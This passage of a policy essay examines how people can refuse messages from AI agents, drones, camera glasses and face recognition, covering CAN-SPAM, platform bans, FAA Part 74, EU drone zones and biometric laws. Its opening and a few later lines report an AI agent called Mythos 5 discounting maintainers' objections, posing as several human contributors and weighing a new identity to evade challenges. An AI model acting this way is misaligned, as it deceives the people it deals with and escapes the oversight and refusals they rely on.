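In the replays, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. Many human programmers keep such a file, so using AI in their own work can lead an agent to discount their objections. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as trouble creating a GitHub account. Against such an agent, a sign-up check protects strangers better than a polite request does. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly concludes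 that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### What US law requires of unwanted email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main US law on unsolicited email. It lets a business email anyone without asking, at home or at work. The sender must identify itself truthfully, avoid deceptive subject lines, make clear that the message is an advertisement, and include a postal address and a way to opt out. After someone opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop. The sender may not charge for opting out or require more than a reply or a visit to a single web page.

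If the energy seller that phoned the bookkeeper's office switched to email, the bookkeeper could therefore stop the messages with a click, an option the telephone rules did not provide. An operator whose agent writes the sales emails has the same duties as one that employs a copywriter, and the Act doesn't require the operator to disclose the use of AI.

The CAN-SPAM Act covers only email whose main purpose is commercial, so it excludes a thank-you note to a programmer and any blog post, forum comment or code submission. None of the recipients in the four cases had a right to opt out under it. Even when the Act applies, recipients cannot sue a sender who ignores an opt-out request, although they can sue over an unlawful robocall. Only the FTC, a few other federal agencies, state attorneys general and the recipient's email provider can bring a case. The maximum penalty exceeds $50,000 per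 email, but few recipients will ever see a sender penalized.

The opt-out also applies to only one sender at a time. If 1,000 people each run an agent that writes once a year to the same well-known programmer, the programmer receives nearly three messages a day. Opting out of every sender would not reduce that year's messages, because each sender writes only once. AI agents make this pattern more likely because they can look up a stranger and write a personal message with almost no effort from the sender.

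### Why there is no do-not-email registry

A registry would solve the problem of the 1,000 senders if they all obeyed it. In CAN-SPAM, Congress asked the FTC to plan one, but the agency advised against it in its June 2004 report to Congress, *National Do Not Email Registry*.

The FTC's main objection was that it could not enforce a registry. Email at the time let senders put almost any address in the "from" line, so investigators often could not tell who had sent a message. Honest companies would have checked the list, but they were not the main source of spam.

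A registry could also have made things worse, because a list of working email addresses is valuable to spammers. Even if the FTC had kept the list secret and removed registered addresses from lists that senders submitted, a spammer could have compared the two versions and learned which addresses were live. The agency was particularly worried about entries that identified children's accounts. The telephone registry carries less of this risk, since a machine can find working phone numbers by dialling them in sequence.

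The FTC recommended that the industry first develop a way to authenticate the origin of email, after which the agency could reconsider. The industry has largely done so. Mail providers now routinely check whether a message came from the domain it names, and since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to pass such checks and offer one-click unsubscribing.

This weakens the enforcement objection for companies that send from their own domains, but it does much less for agents. According to Willison, the AI Village agents used the regular Gmail interface. A message from an ordinary Gmail account passes authentication because it did come from Gmail, but authentication doesn't show who controls the account. The rules for bulk senders start at around 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users, and an agent sending its fifty-ninth email is far below that. Publishing live addresses is also as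 dangerous as before.

### Platform rules and bans on AI contributions

Where no law covers such messages, recipients depend on the platforms' rules. GitHub's terms prohibit accounts registered by bots but permit a "machine account", which a person sets up and takes responsibility for. Under these terms, every automated account should have a person responsible for it, but GitHub does not tell recipients who that person is.

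Some software projects have gone further. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the NetBSD operating system requires its core team's written approval for AI-generated code. Such rules let maintainers close a submission without arguing over it, but they still have to recognize that an AI wrote it. In the matplotlib case, the emoji and the profile revealed the AI, but Mythos 5 posed as several human contributors. The Zurich researchers showed that a ban does little against someone willing to break it secretly.

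Projects can avoid the detection problem by restricting who may submit code. In February 2026 GitHub began letting them limit submissions to existing collaborators or turn submissions off. Either setting blocks agents whether or not they are disclosed. It also shuts out human beginners whom nobody on the project knows yet, so they would bear part of the cost of the maintainers' exit. These are the people the "Good first issue" label is meant to attract.

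### What a refusal addressed to agents would need

To avoid messages from AI agents, a person would need a way to tell when a message comes from one, someone responsible who can stop it, and a place to record the refusal where the agent's software will check. These were available to different degrees in the four incidents.

| Incident | Could recipients tell it was an AI? | Could they find the operator? | Was there a refusal on record? |
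|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Yes, from the email | Yes | No |
| matplotlib | Yes, from the account's profile | No; the operator came forward later, anonymously | Yes, the task was for humans only |
| Reddit | No | Only after the researchers disclosed the study | Yes, in the forum's rules |
| UK AISI test | No, it posed as several people | Only after the institute disclosed the incident | No rule addressed to agents, but reviewers objected repeatedly |

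Sage was the only operator that changed course because recipients objected, and its case was the only one in which recipients could both recognise the AI and find the people in charge. One case cannot show that this is why Sage changed course, and Sage may simply have been more willing to listen. But the recorded refusals in the matplotlib and Reddit cases achieved nothing by themselves.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests that each running instance of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information such as its past incidents, so that other people could decide how to deal with it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the login standards that websites already use, so that an agent could prove which person had authorised it and for what.

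ChatGPT's agent attaches signatures to its web requests, but these identify it only to the website. If such an agent writes an email on a webmail page, the mail provider sees the signature and the recipient does not. The provider would have to pass that information on with the message, much as it already tells recipients whether a message passed its authentication checks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing to others that they are AI.

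An operator can be traceable without being publicly named. A platform could hold the operator's identity, forward refusals and complaints, and disclose the name to a court, much as a licensing authority does with car number plates. Under this arrangement, Shambaugh could have reached the person running the agent on the first day. It would also be fairer to the many programmers who work under pseudonyms than asking every contributor to prove who they are. The refusal should apply to the operator rather than the agent's account, because an agent can change accounts. UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 considered adopting a new identity when people challenged its code.

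The recipient's own email provider is a better place to record the refusal than a central list, which would revive the FTC's worry about harvesting. The bookkeeper could tick "no messages from AI agents" once in the account settings, and the provider would reject anything that carried an agent's label. No list would leave the provider, and the setting would cover all 1,000 senders, including those who planned to write only once. A sender could still learn something from a rejection, so the provider might discard the message silently. Forums and code-hosting sites could offer the same setting to moderators and maintainers.

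Operators would also need to enforce refusals outside the model. AI Village's logs show that one session ended before the agent had typed the body of the email to Pike, and another took over to finish it. A refusal that exists only in one session's text may be missing from the next. Sage's new instruction addresses this by repeating the rule, but a model can still fail to follow an instruction, as the replays showed in a far more extreme setting. A block list in the software that sends the messages would work whatever the model concluded, and it would be easier to build.

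All of this depends on messages carrying the label. Large companies that host agents could attach one automatically, and a law could require them to. But someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer can leave it off, and the message will then look like any other stranger's email. To stop those messages, a provider would again have to guess which ones came from agents, based on the style and volume of what an account sends, and it would block some messages from people.

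## No-fly rules for drones

Most drones navigate by satellite, so their software can check a list of forbidden places before and during a flight. This lets people refuse drones for a whole place. A no-fly zone over the bookkeeper's garden would cover the bookkeeper, the children who come to play and a dinner guest who has never thought about drones. None of them would have to notice the aircraft, find its operator or prove who they are. But the zone would not cover the bookkeeper elsewhere, such as in the park.

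Many consumer drones can already follow a person or fly a planned route on their own, and delivery companies want to send drones far beyond a pilot's sight. In the United States, a start-up ran a voluntary registry of homes, the largest manufacturer built a block into its drones, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the country's airspace, has proposed legal restrictions. None of these measures protects an ordinary home today.

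### A do-not-call list for houses

NoFlyZone.org opened on 10 February 2015, and the press compared it to the Do Not Call Registry. People entered their address for free and confirmed it by email, as Nusca and Zaleski (2015) describe in *NoFlyZone, a ‘Do Not Call’ list for drones*. The company gave the property's coordinates, without the owner's name, to seven makers of drones and drone software. It sent them an updated list every month, according to Popular Science's *Ban Drones From Your Airspace With NoFlyZone*. Each maker decided what to do with the list. Some only passed the information on to pilots, while others programmed their drones to stay out.

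WGBH's *Now you can sign up to keep drones away from your property* (2015) reported over 20,000 sign-ups for NoFlyZone in about two weeks, and cited a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed drone flights over other people's property. Signing up took a few minutes, so nearly all the exit cost was the exposure to drones that remained afterward. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, was not among the six participants named in AIN's *NoFlyZone offers drone privacy zones homeowners* (2015), and NoFlyZone's website warned that registering guaranteed nothing.

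Stuart Banner, a law professor on NoFlyZone's advisory board, thought it didn't matter whether people owned the air above their homes, because two parties can always agree that one of them will stay away. But such an agreement didn't bind pilots whose drones came from manufacturers that hadn't joined it.

NoFlyZone had closed by 2016. Greg McNeal, who had founded another company, AirMap, with NoFlyZone's creator, Ben Marcus, told Splinter in *The service that promised to keep drones away from your home* that residents had "no clear legal basis" for excluding drones, so manufacturers saw no need to take part. Do Not Track had failed for much the same reason. McNeal also said that NoFlyZone had deleted everyone's data. AirMap, which gave pilots a map of airspace that included legal restrictions, raised $15 million in the same period. The comparison is loose because AirMap sold something pilots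 needed, but it fits McNeal's explanation.

Registering also meant giving up some privacy. Vice's *Creating a drone no fly zone above your home* asked why someone who valued privacy would give an unknown company their name, email and home address. Leaving names off the list that went to manufacturers helped only a little, because coordinates identify a house. Anyone with the list could see which households especially disliked being watched, much as a do-not-email list would have shown spammers which addresses were live. The company asked for proof of residence only when someone registered a second property, so a stranger could probably have registered the bookkeeper's house. A public registry could prevent this by checking land records.

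### DJI's geofence

A geofence is a boundary in a drone's software that the aircraft will not cross. DJI began geofencing airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. Its drones would not take off inside a restricted zone, and one that flew up to the edge slowed and hovered. Pilots with permission could unlock some zones. The system covered sites such as government buildings and hospitals, but not homes.

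On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the US with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reported. The new "enhanced warning zones" follow the FAA's maps. DJI argued that operators should decide whether to fly because regulators hold them responsible for their flights. It added that authorities could now find offenders through remote identification, a radio signal that most drones must broadcast and that did not exist when the geofence began.

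Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had made aviation safer. He expected the change to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The FAA told Popular Science that it does not require manufacturers to install geofences and that pilots must obtain any authorisation they need (*New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*).

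DJI's first argument does not justify removing the block, because a pilot can be legally responsible for a flight and still benefit from a drone that prevents mistakes. The second argument is better, though identification helps only after the flight. The geofence had also failed a few days before DJI removed it, when one of the company's drones damaged a firefighting plane inside a temporary restricted area over Los Angeles. One failure is little evidence of how many flights the system prevented, and DJI has no obvious way of counting flights that never took off.

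DJI added and removed its no-fly zones without needing agreement from anyone, not even from the patients in a hospital beneath one. A block built into the drone stops even a careless pilot, which a registry alone cannot do, but the manufacturer can remove it with a software update unless a law requires it.

### Ten years of Section 2209

In Section 2209 of the FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016, Congress gave the FAA 180 days to create a process for operators of fixed sites to request restrictions on nearby drones. The FAA missed that deadline. Congress then required a proposal by March 2019 and a final rule by May 2020, and the agency missed both dates, according to Fox Rothschild's *No fly zones new rules for drones and critical infrastructure* (2026).

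The law also became narrower during the delay. The original list covered energy facilities, refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks, and ended with "other locations that warrant such restrictions". A school or neighbourhood might have argued that it qualified under that phrase. Congress deleted the phrase in 2024, when it added state prisons, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

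The FAA finally published its proposal, a new Part 74 of the aviation regulations, on 6 May 2026. The comment period closed on 6 July, and no final rule had appeared by early December. In the meantime, a private site needs a government sponsor to get a flight restriction, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains.

### Who could apply under Part 74

The FAA's (2026) proposal limits applications to permanent sites in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Most sectors have thresholds, such as 500 megawatts of capacity for a power station or 100,000 barrels a day for an oil refinery.

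| Place | Could it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home | No | No sector includes homes |
| Ordinary school | No | Schools fall under government facilities, where only high-security sites with a national security role are eligible |
| City park with open gates | No | The site must have ticketing or entry controls |
| Amusement park or zoo | Only a very large one | It needs 2.5 million visitors a year and at least 120 open days |
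| Bank headquarters in a city centre | Yes | The financial sector's criteria include headquarters in urban centres |
| State prison | Yes | Congress named state prisons in 2024 |

A bookkeeper at a large bank's headquarters could have a no-fly zone at the office and none at home. The difference follows from the purposes Congress listed for these zones: aviation safety, the protection of people and property on the ground, national security and homeland security. Congress did not list privacy, so a drone that films a family in its garden every afternoon might fall outside these purposes if it endangers no one.

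Eligible sites would still have to justify a restriction. An applicant would have to:

- restrict access on the ground, employ security staff, monitor the site and have equipment that receives drones' identification signals;
- describe drone traffic near the site over the previous 24 months, if it has that information;
- explain how a drone could harm the site, what would follow and how the restriction would fit into its existing security plan;
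- estimate the costs to other users of the airspace and report any sensitive land nearby, such as protected habitats.

If the FAA found the case convincing, it would publish the proposed zone and take public comments for at least 30 days. Approval would last up to five years. The agency estimates that an application would cost $5,000 to $10,000, plus $2,800 for the receiver and $1,000 a year to run it. The total over five years would be $12,800 to $17,800, which is trivial for a refinery but a lot for a school, and schools could not apply anyway. The FAA counts about 125,000 potentially eligible sites and expects a little over 9,000 applications in five years.

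The agency requires applicants to justify a restriction because US law gives the public a right of transit through navigable airspace. It treats restrictions as exceptional, for cases where fences, guards and other measures on the ground are not enough. For someone who objects to a particular flight, this is the opposite of the Do Not Call Registry, which lets people opt out of sales calls without giving a reason.

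### Which drones could still enter

Even a site with a standard restriction could not keep every drone out. The proposal would admit commercial pilots with an FAA certificate, delivery companies, crop sprayers and government agencies. They would have to broadcast their identification, notify the site's manager and cross as quickly as practicable. The manager could not refuse them. The FAA reasons that these operators have passed safety and security checks, so the ban would mainly affect recreational pilots.

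A stricter "special" restriction would require permission from both the responsible federal agency and the FAA. It would be available only to federal security and military sites and to other eligible sites that the FAA or a federal security agency sponsors.

Both kinds of zone would stop at the property line and, for most sites, at 400 feet. A drone hovering just outside could still film inside, and the FAA asked for comments on whether some zones should extend further. A zone would not physically block drones. The proposal calls it a "virtual no trespassing sign" and does not let sites jam or capture drones, although manufacturers could use the public database of zones to build geofences.

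No-fly rules can have an effect when officials enforce them. During the 2026 football World Cup, US authorities seized drones and charged pilots who flew too close to events. One was a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston (Skores, 2026, *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*). A penalty alone cannot deter pilots who don't know about a restriction, which is a reason to combine legal zones with geofences or at least prominent warnings.

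### What a householder can do now

An American who objects to drones over their home has to rely mostly on state law and a Supreme Court case, *United States v. Causby* (1946). Military planes had flown so low over a North Carolina farm that frightened chickens died flying into the walls. The Court held that the government had to compensate the farmer because the flights were low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the use of the land. It rejected the old idea that a landowner owns all the air above their land, but held that a landowner must have "exclusive control of the immediate reaches of the enveloping atmosphere", a passage that NoFlyZone (2015) quoted in a filing to the US Commerce Department.

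The Court never said how high the "immediate reaches" extend. A drone that hovers at head height over a patio is almost certainly within them, and one that crosses once at 300 feet probably is not. For cases in between, a householder would have to go to court to find out.

States may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, but the FAA accepts that they may generally legislate on other matters, such as trespass, harassment and privacy, if their laws do not conflict with its rules. In Nevada, an owner or occupier can sue over a drone flight below 250 feet, with some exceptions, but only if the same operator has flown that low over the property before and has been told to stop. Bystanders must therefore opt out with each operator separately, and they cannot sue under this law over an operator's first low flight. Florida forbids people to use a drone to record someone on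 private property for surveillance without written consent if that person can reasonably expect privacy. Its law presumes that expectation when nobody could see the person from the ground, even if a drone could see them from the air.

Florida's approach suits the bookkeeper's garden better because the harm usually comes from the camera, and the rule applies whether or not the drone crosses the property line. But the bookkeeper must show that the operator was recording and meant to conduct surveillance, which is hard to prove from the ground.

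In comments on drone regulation, the privacy group EPIC argues that the consumer privacy laws of about 20 states place no meaningful limit on what drone operators collect. It also notes that some homeowners have illegally shot drones down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so these homeowners can face much more serious charges than the pilot.

A landowner does firmly control the ground. The National Park Service has banned people from launching or landing drones on its land since 2014, and many cities do the same in their parks. These bans stop pilots from launching inside a park, but not from the pavement outside.

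### Finding the operator

Nevada's rule requires the householder to tell the operator to stop, and remote identification makes that easier. Under an FAA rule published in January 2021, most drones must broadcast an identifier, their position and the location of either the pilot's controls or the take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal, in many cases with a free phone app, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a registered owner.

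If the app shows that the pilot is standing at the end of the street, the bookkeeper can walk over and object or, if that seems unwise, give the drone's identifier to the police. People who receive messages from AI agents can't trace the sender this way.

Remote identification has gaps that affect householders. Recreational pilots don't have to register or remotely identify a drone that weighs under 250 grams, and many popular camera drones are designed to weigh just less than that. The drone that hit the firefighting plane was one of these. The FBI traced its pilot by other means, but police are unlikely to put the same effort into a complaint about a drone over a garden. The householder also has to notice the drone and open the app while it is in range. The signal's range in practice is uncertain, and the FAA asked for data on it in the Part 74 proposal.

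Long-distance flights will create a different difficulty, because the person responsible could be in an office in another city. A separate rule, Part 108, would let drones routinely fly beyond their operators' sight. It had a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 and was still under government review four days earlier, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A large delivery company would be easy to identify and could keep its own list of addresses to avoid, but the right of transit does not oblige it to.

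### If every home could refuse

Giving homes the protection that prisons may get would burden other households. Suppose a delivery drone flies in a straight line over 20 houses, and one household in ten has refused all flights. The chance that none of the 20 has refused is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. About seven flights in eight would need a detour, although nine households in ten had no objection. Drones could often follow the streets instead, so the refusals would mostly lengthen routes rather than end deliveries.

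The FAA took a similar view when the railway industry asked it to consider restrictions along roughly 140,000 miles of track. It answered that closing so much airspace would conflict with the public's right of transit.

Most of the conflict would be avoided if householders could bar drones from hovering, flying low or recording over their homes, but still let them cross at a reasonable height. The proposed rule for infrastructure already takes this approach, allowing drones to cross in the shortest practicable time. NoFlyZone planned a setting to admit parcel drones and exclude camera drones, but that distinction no longer works well because delivery drones use cameras to navigate. A modern version would have to limit which images the operator keeps.

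Shared buildings would also need a rule about who decides. The Part 74 proposal requires everyone with a legal interest in a property to agree before anyone applies. In a block of 40 flats, that would let one resident who likes parcel deliveries overrule 39 neighbours.

### Drone zones in the European Union

European law recognises privacy as a reason to keep drones out of a place. Article 15 of Regulation 2019/947 lets member states create geographical zones for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. Within a zone, a state can prohibit some or all flights, require prior permission, or admit only drones with certain features, such as remote identification. States must publish the zones in a common digital format so drone software can read them.

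Article 15 gives governments the power to create no-fly zones, so a resident of a country that creates them only around airports and prisons has no right under it to demand one for their own home. Germany, however, has used the power to protect housing. Since 2021, a pilot there has generally needed the express consent of the owner, or of someone else entitled to use the property, before flying over a residential plot. Exceptions include flights above 100 metres that meet further conditions and drones of up to 250 grams that cannot record or transmit images or sound.

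The German rule requires prior consent, which spares householders almost all the work. They do not have to register, give a company their address or watch for drones. A tenant's consent can matter as well as a landlord's. The height exception lets delivery drones pass overhead, while the exception for light drones depends on whether the aircraft can record, which is what most people in a garden care about.

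If a pilot ignored the rule, a German householder would still have to find them. EU law does not generally require the lightest drones to transmit identification by radio. It does require the operator of almost any drone with a camera, however light, to register and to mark the registration number on the aircraft, but someone on the ground can read the number only if the drone lands or crashes.

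## Smart glasses, face recognition and robots in public places

A no-fly zone protects everyone inside it, but no similar zone protects a person walking home past a stranger in camera glasses or shopping under a supermarket's cameras.

### What the glasses record and what the light shows

The best-known camera glasses come from Meta. Its manufacturing partner, EssilorLuxottica, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*). The wearer takes a photo or video by pressing a button on the frame or speaking a command. Microphones pick up sound, and the wearer can stream live to Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns (Fortune, 2026).

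The glasses also have an AI assistant that analyses what the camera sees, so a wearer can ask it to translate a menu or find a set of keys. To improve the product, contractors may review pictures that wearers share with the assistant, after filtering meant to remove identifying details. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a lawsuit, filed that year, which alleges that reviewers in Kenya saw people changing clothes and using the bathroom. The wearer may have accepted such reviews in Meta's terms, but the other people in the picture have not.

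A white light on the front of Meta's smart glasses blinks while the wearer takes a photo, records a video or streams. According to Meta (2026), the light has no off switch, and covering it disables the camera. Some people sold a service that disabled the light, so in July 2026 Meta announced that the camera would also shut down if the glasses detected damage to the light. A further upgrade followed within weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*. Meta did not publish how quickly the camera shuts down after someone tampers with the light.

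On most models the light stays off when only the AI assistant is using the camera. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives two reasons: people would stop noticing a light that blinked at every question, and they care most about pictures that someone keeps. The first reason is plausible, but a passer-by who sees no light can no longer conclude that the camera is off. Kimery (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*, treats this as a serious weakness in Meta's case.

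It may become harder for bystanders to know when smart glasses are recording them. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Financial Times report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask what they had seen or heard. Executives discussed leaving the recording light off in this mode. Meta would not store the raw recordings, and the plans could change. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a 150-person video study in which recording that started only when someone spoke did better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear.

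### Whether people notice the light

Meta advertises "a light you can't miss" on its smart glasses in *Privacy, built in every pair*, and it tested the brightness for daytime use. But *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) draws on YouTube videos by owners of the glasses, who found the light hard to notice by day and easier to notice at night.

In the Chinese survey for *Mind the Gap*, 41 per cent of potential bystanders and 35 per cent of wearers considered the recording light on smart glasses sufficient. Around four in ten bystanders thought the light too small, about as many said that people could cover it, and 38 per cent said that it meant nothing to someone unfamiliar with it. The survey probably overstates how well the light works in the street, because the researchers had shown everyone annotated photographs of it and explained its meaning beforehand. The bystanders also came from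 university mailing lists, and people with less education or less interest in gadgets may know even less about the light.

About 72 per cent of these bystanders wanted a sound as well. Meta rejects this because only the wearer can hear the shutter sound and making it audible at a distance would be impractical. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people preferred a physical shutter over the lens, since they could see that the camera was blocked. A closed shutter would also show bystanders that the AI assistant wasn't receiving images of them from the camera.

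In *Mind the Gap*, 80 per cent of bystanders said they would avoid the camera if someone near them recorded with such glasses in a shopping mall. Between a quarter and a half, depending on the place, said they would ask the wearer to stop. In a meeting room, 35 per cent said they would put up with it, compared with 10 to 15 per cent elsewhere. Refusing an AI note-taker at work is similarly difficult. These figures measure intentions, and many people who intend to object to a stranger will not do so.

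Bystanders who don't trust the recording light on Meta glasses can now install Zuckoff, an app that warns them when the glasses are nearby, as Slashdot's *'Zuckoff' App Detects Meta Smartglasses* (2026) reports. The warning doesn't show whether the glasses are recording, so people may move away from wearers who are only listening to music.

Uncertainty about whether smart glasses are recording also causes problems for wearers. The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against 'pervert glasses'* (2026) describes a correspondent who had lost the charging case for his glasses and wore them only as sunglasses. At an outdoor play, a parent of one of the young actors accused him of secretly filming. Meta launched a version without a camera in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback*. Its owners will avoid such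 accusations only if strangers can tell the two versions apart.

### Face recognition in consumer glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students used Meta's glasses, the face search engine PimEyes and public databases to identify strangers. Collins writes that they found names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and in several cases approached the people and confirmed the details in conversation. The students did not need face recognition from Meta, because they could identify people with a photograph and a web browser.

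In June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put a face recognition feature, known internally as NameTag, into the glasses' companion app. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, the independent researcher Buchodi (2026) ran the code on a test photo. The code turned the face into a list of 2,048 numbers, searched for a similar list stored on the phone, found one and displayed the message "Person Recognized".

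Buchodi had to start this process by hand and found no sign that it was active for ordinary users. According to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026), Meta removed the code a day after the report, when the app was on more than 50 million phones, and called the feature exploratory. The digital rights group EFF says Meta has declined to say whether NameTag will return.

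The episode shows that a company could use an app update to add the ability to identify passers-by to glasses people already own, with no visible change to the frame. A bystander who had come to accept the glasses as an ordinary camera would have no reason to reconsider. The episode does not show that Meta was identifying passers-by.

### Takhshid's privacy frictions

The law professor Takhshid (2024) argues in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* that regulators should address the problem through design. A privacy friction is a noticeable step, built into the device, that alerts people when it is collecting their image or voice and gives them a chance to object. The law would presume that anyone who doesn't object consents, so this is an opt-out with a compulsory warning.

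Takhshid leaves the choice of design open. A 2009 bill in Congress, which never passed, would have required phone cameras to make an audible shutter sound. The makers of the Rewind Pendant, an AI necklace that records conversations, considered storing only the voices of people who had agreed aloud. Takhshid thinks this could be an effective friction, though the makers would still need to deal with children whose voices the necklace picked up.

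The main argument for the proposal is that written notices reach only the buyer. Takhshid also points out that companies already ask wearers to respect other people's wishes, which leaves bystanders relying on each wearer's manners. A rule about the device would also apply to inconsiderate wearers.

Presumed consent is the weaker half. Takhshid compares it to contracts that bind a buyer who has had notice and a chance to return the product, and acknowledges that critics call consent in such contracts a fiction. A buyer usually has days to decide, but two people walking towards each other at a normal pace close a five-metre gap in less than two seconds, which is hardly enough time to see a light, understand it and speak. The presumption is fairer in a conversation, where the person can ask the wearer to stop before saying anything more.

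Takhshid's proposal also protects fewer people than its name suggests. It covers the person the device targets but not people it records incidentally. If the stranger films the street and the bookkeeper walks through the frame, the bookkeeper would have no right to notice. The narrower group is much easier to warn, but it may exclude most of the people the glasses record.

Frictions take up the wearer's time and attention, and Takhshid accepts that they could be a nuisance. For some blind wearers they would be more than a nuisance. In *WhatsAI* (2025), a blind co-author describes using the glasses in airports as a "very transformational experience". Blind users can also get help from sighted people through the glasses, using services such as Be My Eyes and Aira. In August 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs to an Irish charity for people with sight loss (Moon, 2026, *Meta is giving away 15,000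 AI glasses*).

Suppose a blind traveller asks the glasses 40 questions between the airport entrance and the gate. If each question triggers a loud announcement, the traveller draws strangers' attention 40 times for reading signs that other passengers read in silence. *WhatsAI* lists the glasses' inconspicuous look as one of their attractions, but that look is what worries bystanders. Calls for a ban in Germany have run into the same conflict, which Köver (2026) explores with visually impaired people in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt*.

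Disabled people can be bystanders as well as wearers. Takhshid notes that a warning light does not help someone who cannot see it, but a sound would. So a rule that favours silent signals helps blind wearers but leaves blind passers-by uninformed.

A reasonable compromise would require a conspicuous signal when the glasses save or share a picture or identify someone, but not when they describe a scene and discard the image. Meta's policy on the light already draws a similar line, but the company can change it. A law would have to forbid storage and human review of images taken without a signal, and regulators would need access to check. Face recognition is harder to fit into this rule, since a blind person may want to know which friend has just entered the room. The glasses could identify friends who had agreed to it, but they would have to examine every other face in the room to find them.

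### Scanning everyone to find a few

Shops and police forces use face recognition to look for people on a watchlist. Software converts each face in a camera's view into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It compares the template with those on the watchlist and sends an alert if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the listed people but also flags more people who merely resemble them.

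The software has to measure a face to check whether it is on the list, so it scans everyone who passes. Anyone who does not want to be scanned has to stay out of the camera's view.

London's Metropolitan Police, Britain's heaviest user of live face recognition, mostly runs it from vans. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, which led to 962 arrests, or one for roughly every 3,200 scans. Ten alerts were false, and eight of those involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably, but they are a reason to keep tracking false alerts by race. The figures also don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

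A false alert can harm the person it flags. In February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, who volunteers against knife crime, after a face recognition system mistook him for someone on a watchlist. They held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints.

The Met puts up signs, announces its operations and says that people may choose not to walk past the cameras. But during a trial in Romford in 2019, officers stopped a man who covered his face as he passed, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he argued with them.

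In October 2025 the Met also began a pilot with cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London. The Met uses them only during operations, when officers are nearby. If cameras like these ran every working day on the bookkeeper's route, a five-minute detour each way to avoid them would take about 37 hours a year.

The clearest retail figures come from a 2024 trial by Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery company, which tested face recognition in 25 supermarkets to spot people it had banned for theft or violence. Over about six months, the system scanned nearly 226 million faces, counting repeat visits. It produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or one correct alert for every 187,000 scans. Serious harmful behaviour fell by an estimated 16 per cent, according to an evaluation.

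New Zealand's privacy commissioner found in June 2025 that a trial of face recognition in supermarkets complied with the law, partly because the stores deleted almost all the scans within a minute. The system benefits checkout staff who face violent customers. The burden on each shopper is small, but it falls on all of them, and a family with only one affordable supermarket nearby cannot easily shop elsewhere. During the trial, staff in Rotorua mistook a woman for a banned thief and challenged her while she was shopping. The company blamed human error, but that explanation does little to reassure a customer who has to keep using the store.

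### Consent, bans and signs

Laws differ in how much they leave to the person in front of the camera.

| Rule | What operators must do | What a bystander must do | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Get written consent before scanning a face | Nothing | Exempts state and local government, including the police, and many financial firms |
| EU data protection law | Have explicit consent or another narrow legal ground before identifying someone by their face | Nothing | National laws can supply other grounds |
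| EU AI Act | Police may not use live face recognition in public places | Nothing | Exceptions for serious crimes, imminent threats and searches for missing people, with prior authorisation |
| New York City law (2021) | Shops, restaurants and entertainment venues must post a sign | Read the sign and decide whether to enter | Requires no consent |

The Illinois law works because people can enforce it themselves. Someone whose face a company scans without consent can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over its photo-tagging feature. In 2024 the state limited each person to one award per company for repeated scans, which reduced the sums at stake, but people can still sue.

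A shop cannot practically get written consent from everyone who walks in, so the Illinois rule comes close to banning watchlists. Amazon's Ring responded to the rule by leaving Illinois out when it added familiar-face recognition to its doorbells in December 2025. Couriers there avoid the scan even if they have never heard of the law.

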